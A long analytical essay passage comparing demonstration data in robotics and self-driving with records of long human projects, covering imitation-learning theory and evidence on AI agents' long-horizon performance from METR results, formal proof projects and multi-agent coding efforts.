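Robotics and self-driving cars also began with almost no recordings of the behavior developers wanted. The internet has plenty of writing about folding towels and driving, but that writing doesn't include how far a hand moved or when a driver braked. Companies in both fields have spent years making demonstration data, which are recordings of skilled people doing a task for a machine to imitate. Their results give some idea of what a large collection of project records could achieve.

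### Recording people at physical work

The most direct method is teleoperation, in which a person remotely controls a robot as it repeats a task such as folding a towel. Cameras film the scene while sensors record the position of every joint, so the recording contains exactly the movements a model has to produce. But every hour of data occupies a robot and a trained operator. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a low-cost station costs about $20,000. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, from the newsletter insidecm, puts the going rate in China at 500 to 1,000 yuan (roughly $70 to $140) per hour of recorded movement. Labor accounts for at least 265 yuan of that rate, although the operators earn only 21 to 26 yuan an hour, so each usable hour seems to take at least ten hours of paid work.

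Cheaper methods don't use a robot to collect the data. Some collectors use a hand-held gripper with a camera attached. Others wear a camera on their heads and use their own hands, and software estimates their hand movements and converts them into movements a robot could make. *AoE* (2026) puts the equipment for one collector at over $50,000 for teleoperation and $300 to $800 for a hand-held gripper. The estimated movements are less accurate than a robot's own measurements, and a human hand can do things that a gripper can't.

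Researchers also pool their recordings. In 2023 Google DeepMind and 33 academic laboratories released Open X-Embodiment, which combines 60 datasets from 22 types of robot. A model trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than methods that individual laboratories had developed for their own robots. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that a later model could learn new tasks from 50 to 100 demonstrations.

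The largest collections now belong to start-ups such as Generalist and Dyna Robotics, which train their models mostly or entirely on recordings of people.

| Collection | Hours | How people recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | Teleoperation by 50 people over 12 months |
| Open X-Embodiment | 2,000–3,000 | Pooled robot datasets |
| AgiBot World | 2,976 | Teleoperation of 100 robots |
| Physical Intelligence's data for its π0 model | Over 10,000 | Robots of seven types |
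| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | Head-worn cameras on 14,228 factory workers |
| Generalist's data for GEN-1 | Over 500,000 | Low-cost wearable devices |
| Dyna Robotics' data for DYNA-2 | Over 1 million | Head-worn cameras |

### The 100,000-year gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model of text and images. The largest robot dataset at the time held about one year of data and had taken about a year to collect. At that rate, by his estimate, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up.

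Goldberg doubts that simulation or web video can close the gap soon. Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but when a robot handles objects, an error of less than a millimeter can make it drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't recover precise finger movements from it. Goldberg would rather use conventional engineering to make robots good enough for paid work and let them collect data on the job. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years of sorting packages.

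Less than three months later, Generalist claimed in a section heading of *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that robotics is "No Longer Limited By Data". The company had 270,000 hours of recordings, equal to 31 years of continuous recording, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. That was far more than Goldberg's one year, but at that rate collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. Generalist's claim therefore holds only if robots need far less data than language models do. Goldberg still described the shortage as massive in an interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

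Generalist's later results suggest that robots may need less robot data, at least for simple tasks. The company trained GEN-1 on its recordings of people, without robot data, then added about one hour of robot data per task. GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on three tasks: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 had averaged 64% on them, and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining had averaged 19%. Generalist ran these tests itself, and it says that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on every task. It had also improved its training methods, so more data can't explain all of the gain from 64% to 99%.

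### What additional hours bring

Ma and colleagues compared the two kinds of data directly. They pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of head-worn video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. On tasks missing from those demonstrations, the robot data soon stopped helping, while the human video kept reducing the error. The researchers attribute this to variety, since robots mostly repeat scripted tasks at fixed workstations. The error after training on D hours of human video fitted

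L = a − b × ln D

where a and b are constants. It fell from 0.0234 at 100 hours to 0.0204 at 5,000, so each doubling of the data reduced it by only 2% to 3%.

*EgoStudy* (2026) warns that such measurements don't show whether a robot performs better. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) gives some evidence that it does. With the robot data held fixed, success on four real tasks rose with each increase in human video, from none to 7,831 hours. *ZEGO* (2026) cites a much larger test by Dyna Robotics, in which the average score on 14 tasks rose from 20% to 53% as the human video increased from 1,000 hours to a million. Many news reports gave the final figure as 80–90%, but *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* (topicqueue) points out that this was for a single manufacturing task.

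Dyna's gain is about 11 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data. If the trend continued, the 10 million hours the company is aiming for would raise the average to 64%. Such increases are affordable when a camera on a worker's head records the work, but at the earlier estimate of $40,000 per project record, going from 10,000 records to 100,000 would cost another $3.6 billion.

Buying varied records might help more than buying many similar ones. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that the diversity of human video improves results independently of its length, and Generalist found that data quality and diversity mattered more than volume.

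### Ten billion miles of driving

Tesla and Waymo have collected driving data in different ways. Tesla's customers drive with its Full Self-Driving software switched on, but must watch the road and take over when necessary. By May 2026 they had driven more than 10 billion miles this way and were adding about 29 million a day, Carscoops reports. Waymo operates a much smaller fleet of its own, with nobody in the driver's seat, and tests its software on billions of simulated miles. A simulator can change a situation from a real drive, for example by making a cyclist turn earlier.

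In January 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data because "Reality has a super long tail of complexity" (quoted in CleanTechnica, *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?*, 2026). Tesla passed that total in May but still had no unsupervised version for its customers. Its robotaxis had driven a million unsupervised miles by early September (Dow, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, 2026). In December the company said they had passed 10 million "autonomous" miles, but didn't say whether these included supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

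Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles by October (Waymo, 2026). The company analyzed the first 220 million and found 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than among human drivers in the same areas. But its cars still handle some rare situations badly. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars were driving past stopped school buses, and further incidents followed. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting (thevergetoday.pages.dev, 2026).

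| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of data | Customers' supervised driving | Its own driverless cars and simulation |
| Miles | Over 10 billion by May 2026 | 270 million by October 2026, plus billions simulated |
| What it still lacked | An unsupervised version for customers, as of May | Reliable behavior around school buses and emergency vehicles |

Waymo argues that improving a driver-assistance system is a "false summit" because neither simulated nor supervised miles can replace driving with nobody at the wheel, according to Electrek. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that this argument favors the company with the most driverless miles. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Because their sensors differ, the two companies' records can't show which kind of data is better.

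A huge number of miles can contain few examples of the events that matter. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would occur about 1,000 times in 10 billion miles but only 27 times in 270 million. Tesla should have far more of these examples, but when a driver takes over, the recording doesn't show whether the software would have coped alone.

### How copying an expert can go wrong

A clean demonstration rarely shows how to recover from a mistake. Dean Pomerleau faced this problem in the late 1980s while training a small neural network to steer a van. Human drivers kept the van in the middle of its lane, so the network had no examples of returning from the edge. Pomerleau made such examples by shifting the recorded images sideways and calculating the steering that would bring the van back to the middle.

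Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how much damage such gaps can do. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing at most 1 if it goes wrong, and a model differs from the expert on a fraction ε of steps in the situations the expert encountered. Then

cost of the model ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001 per step, the model has about a 10% chance of making at least one mistake. That mistake can put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it may get all the remaining steps wrong. The expected number of wrong steps can therefore reach about 10% of 100, or 10. If every mistake affected only one step, the expected number would be 100 × 0.001, or 0.1.

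The limit of T²ε is a worst case, but some tasks reach it. If a model copies 99.9% of the expert's steps correctly, the limit on extra cost over 1,000 steps is 1,000, which is the highest total cost possible, so the formula guarantees nothing.

### Correcting the learner in its own situations

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects examples where the model actually goes wrong:

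1. An expert does the task, and the model trains on the recording.
2. The model tries the task itself.
3. The expert marks what they would have done in each situation the model reached.
4. The developer adds these answers to the earlier data and trains the model again.
5. The model makes another attempt, and the process repeats.

After enough rounds, the extra cost is roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, u is about 1 and the extra cost in the example falls from 10 to about 0.1. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than the one for plain copying.

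The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game. Adding ordinary human laps to the training data barely helped, because the laps were all similar and people seldom left the track. With DAgger, the model stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training.

Robotics companies now use the same principle. In Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), an operator watches a robot work and takes over when it makes a mistake. The robot also practices alone, using reinforcement learning. During training, a second model estimates how close the robot is to finishing, which can help trace a failure to its cause. For example, if the robot can't insert the coffee holder into an espresso machine, it may have grasped the holder at the wrong angle earlier. This training more than doubled the number of espresso drinks the robot completed per hour.

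People can sometimes correct a robot by speaking to it instead of controlling it. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes people talking a robot through cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. The company then trained another model to generate such instructions, so the robot could do the task without a person or new teleoperation. The training data for π0.7 also included poor attempts, labeled by quality and speed so that the model could learn from them without treating them as good examples.

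A language model agent that edits files or runs commands changes the situation it acts in next, much as a robot does, so its errors can compound. Physical Intelligence says compounding errors are a smaller problem for language models because their output is static, which is true of a model that answers a single question. When users correct an agent, their corrections play a similar role to an operator's takeovers.

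### When longer tasks do not multiply errors

The T²ε result seems to imply that imitating records of month-long projects is hopeless. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that it isn't, provided that certain conditions hold:

- The model trains with the same loss that language models use, applied to the expert's actions.
- It uses the same parameters at every step.
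- Some setting of those parameters reproduces the expert's behavior exactly.
- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation.

Then, with high probability,

lost reward ≤ 8R × log(2M / δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward for a task, M is the number of behaviors the model can choose from, n is the number of demonstrations, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. If each step earns up to 1, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. If the whole project earns a single score between 0 and 1, the bound doesn't depend on length.

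The improvement comes from considering the whole trajectory at once. Until the model first acts differently from the expert, both have encountered the same situations, so the chance that they ever differ is the same whether the expert or the model is doing the task. If that chance is 1%, the model loses at most 1% of the total reward, however many steps the task has.

Foster and colleagues also show that, under these conditions, no method of interactive correction can do better in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make imitation worse. But the experts were trained programs, which are far more consistent than people.

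When the expert's choices vary and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. It is also hard to meet the condition that the model can reproduce the expert when the data are project records. Whatever its parameters, a model could not reliably predict the billing engineer's change of plan from files that leave out the finance meeting. More complete records would help, but adding records with the same gap might not.

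### How far the comparison holds for projects

Agent developers could borrow an approach from robotics, which is to combine a large amount of cheap, imperfect data with a small amount of exact data. Revision histories and finished work could be the cheap data, and a few complete project records the exact data. However, finished work leaves out most of the process, while head-worn video shows all of it, though with human hands instead of a robot's. Software that records office workers during their normal jobs would be a closer equivalent to that video, but it raises the same objections as selling their messages.

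Corrections could be cheaper than full recordings. If an engineer spent 40 hours correcting an agent's attempt at the billing project, the work would cost $10,000 at the $250 an hour that Kim's estimate implies, a quarter of the price of recording the whole project. The corrections would also address mistakes the agent makes, which a recording of an expert may never show.

But Physical Intelligence points out that corrections depend on a person noticing the right moment to intervene. An operator notices immediately when a robot knocks over a cup, but the one-night billing design looked sound for a week, so nobody would have intervened. Some mistakes in projects are also hard to undo, so u is large. If an agent had switched billing off for a night, an expert who took over the next morning couldn't have recovered the missed payments by writing better code.

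An even bigger difference is how often the tasks can be repeated. If an average trip is ten miles, Tesla's fleet records 10,000 trips in about five minutes, while 10,000 projects like the billing migration take 1.6 million working hours. Robot tasks are also short enough that a developer can run many rounds of corrections in a week. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence still presented tasks "longer than ten minutes" as an advance. If feedback on each round took a month, the racing game's 15 rounds would take 15 months.

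Any affordable collection of recorded projects would also contain few examples of rare events. If one project in 1,000 involved a particular kind of crisis, 10,000 recorded projects would include only about ten examples. Developers would probably have to create such cases deliberately, as Waymo does in simulation.

Unlike a robot or a self-driving car, an agent working on a software project can retry a decision from a saved workspace a thousand times without wearing out a machine or endangering anyone. But the developer would still have to invent replies from other people in the project, such as the finance team.

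## What agents can already do on week-long and longer work

If a scarcity of project records limits agents, their progress should have slowed once tasks took a person longer than about a day. The best agents passed that length in early 2026. Since then, METR has extended its tests to longer tasks, and teams of agents have finished several projects that would take people months or years.

### METR's November update

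By May 2026 METR was warning that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) presented METR's updated results. The update added tasks that would take people far longer and others that no program can score, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

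That doubling time, about 110 days, lies between the two that METR measured with its previous tasks: 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. There is no clear slowdown, although the differences between the two sets of tasks could hide a small one. If the trend continues, horizons will grow from 40 hours to a working month of 167 hours in about seven and a half months, or by mid-2027. A 2025 extrapolation of the older trend gave mid-2028 at the earliest.

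Even forecasters who expected fast progress have revised their estimates. In January, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. The November result is at the optimistic end of the first forecast and well short of the second.

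A 50% success rate is an average, and an agent's reliability can vary widely from task to task. According to METR, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a horizon of a week may likewise be reliable on some week-long tasks and consistently fail at others.

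### How reliable the figures are

Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The measured horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its suite in January 2026, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, mainly because the tasks were different. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

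ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and agents would be improving faster than METR's chart shows.

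Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. They reanalyzed 228 of METR's older tasks with the formula

log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time, α is the agent's ability and β sets how strongly difficulty matters. METR's original method assumes that f is a straight line, so that doubling the human time always makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine f and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

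This makes the recent growth more impressive, because it happened where f is steeper. But nobody knows the shape of f for tasks that take weeks. If those tasks require skills that agents can't learn from the available data, f should become steeper there, and METR would need many more long tasks to detect the change.

The data also can't show why agents fail at long tasks. METR records whether the final result was right, but not where an attempt went wrong. Analysts can infer an agent's failure rate during a task by comparing its results on short and long tasks, but only if the start of a long task is about as hard as a complete short one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) tested this assumption in a controlled task and found that it didn't hold. The curve of success rate against task length is therefore weak evidence that agents make fewer mistakes as a task goes on. It also can't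 distinguish agents that lose track of a good plan from agents that start with a bad one.

### Tasks that require judgment

METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another test, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The newest models had improved, though. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, while a year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". METR included only a few such tasks, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

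Tests on real work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap using data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is indirect because Naam calculated those estimates from the models' scores on a different index.

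Part of the gap may come from whose work is timed. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff in one comparison. If OpenAI's figures reflect the time its own employees would need, 16 minutes of their work might take an outsider between 80 minutes and almost five hours. That would shrink the gap from 33 times to about two to seven times. The remainder could come from vague instructions, impossible tasks or a lack of judgment.

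### Three mathematical projects

Agents have finished much larger projects in mathematics, where proof checkers can verify the results. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

| Project | Agents and time | What people had already written | Who directed the agents |
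|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens, 11 days | A complete published proof | One Anthropic researcher |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Dozens, 24 days | A proof of about 15,000 pages, with some errors | Axiom Math's staff |
| Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000, 88 hours | No published solution | OpenAI |

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first project, in which agents had to turn a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into one that a program could check. Andrew Wiles had worked on the theorem for about seven years before announcing a proof in 1993, and he and Richard Taylor needed another year to close a gap in it. The papers they published in 1995 contain the argument that worked and little of what Wiles tried first. Because the agents started from a known argument, the most important decisions had already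 been made for them.

Axiom Math's project was similar but larger. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. The odd order theorem, one part of the classification of these groups, originally took 255 pages to prove, and Georges Gonthier and colleagues needed six years to produce a computer-checked proof of it. Axiom reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its agents' work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

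The Navier–Stokes result is harder to explain without some ability to conduct research. OpenAI's agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. They had no finished proof to follow, but they may have started from a human idea. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says that prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool during the previous two months couldn't have influenced the model. If Buckmaster is right, people made the most important decision by choosing the method, but if OpenAI is right, the agents found a promising approach to a famous problem without a record of anyone else doing so.

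Formal mathematics is unusually easy to divide among agents. Once someone states an intermediate result exactly, one agent can prove it while others use it, and none needs to know how the others are working. A proof checker also catches failed attempts automatically, so a company with 10,000 agents can pursue many approaches at once and keep whatever passes. This makes it less important that any single agent knows when to give up.

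### Large programs and their defects

Cotra's software examples include a C compiler, a browser and the port of a large game. Such projects would take people weeks or months, and Cotra notes that the agents didn't do them perfectly.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, describes how sixteen agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux, but it relies on GCC, an established compiler, for a small part that an ordinary PC needs to start up. The programs it produces run slowly, and by the end of the project new features often broke existing ones.

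The agents chose their own tasks and marked them as taken in a shared folder. This worked while they had many separate tests to pass. When they moved on to compiling Linux, which is one very large program, they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the files, which left each agent a different set to work on. A person had to work out how to divide the project, and GCC, an existing program written by people, served as the checker.

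Cursor's agents wrote a browser of more than a million lines in about a week. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), the company reports that when all agents had equal status, they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. It then assigned some agents to plan and others to carry out the plans. The first programmers who tried to build the published code complained that it didn't compile, and a later working version displayed pages with visible errors.

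These projects suggest that agents could write large programs before they could manage the work, which fits the idea that models learn programming better than project management from public data. The projects are from early 2026, however, and newer models may organize themselves better. On MirrorCode, where existing programs show what the agents' versions should do, agents later finished some week-long tasks with far less help.

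Cotra suggests that agents may not need to manage a long project as one task. Debugging a single failed test is hard to split among several people because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a team may even work better with a design document and separate assignments. Agents that can reliably do two weeks of work might therefore complete much longer projects, with some managing and others doing the individual tasks.

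Cotra doubts that dividing long projects among agents will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Another difficulty is that if a managing agent had divided the billing project's one-night design into ten assignments, ten agents could have completed them all before anyone spoke to the finance team.

### Two explanations for the pattern

These results may mean that a lack of project records never held agents back. Agents' time horizons grew from hours to a week, and their evaluation designs improved, without a known collection of month-long human records. AI companies may have bought such records privately, but judging by the amounts they are known to have paid, any collection was probably small.

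On the other reading, records don't matter where a program can check the work but still matter where people have to judge it. The mathematical projects and METR's judgment tasks fit this reading. However, slow feedback would produce the same pattern even if records were plentiful, because reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts. Suppose a program can score a piece of code in one minute, while a researcher needs four hours to judge the design of an evaluation. One computer could score 10,000 pieces in a week, but one researcher would need about 20 years to judge 10,000 designs.

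To separate the two causes, it helps to look for tasks where one is present without the other.

| | People have written down much of the reasoning | People have written down little of it |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check the result | Turning published proofs into computer-checked ones: agents succeed | The Navier–Stokes problem, if OpenAI's account is right: agents succeed |
| People have to judge the result | Scoring philosophical arguments: models do worse than people | Designing evaluations: none of the designs was useful |

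The results differ between the rows but not between the columns. Philosophers publish their objections, replies and changes of mind, and scoring an argument doesn't take weeks, so a shortage of written deliberation or of records of long projects can't easily explain why models score arguments badly. Slow or unclear feedback is a more likely cause, although there are only four cases and the parties dispute one of them.

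Project records could still help, either as examples for models to imitate or as a guide for building better scoring methods. METR could test this on a small scale, because its staff have designed many evaluations. If their drafts, discussions and rejected ideas helped a model design a useful evaluation, and their finished evaluations alone didn't, that would be direct evidence that such records are valuable.
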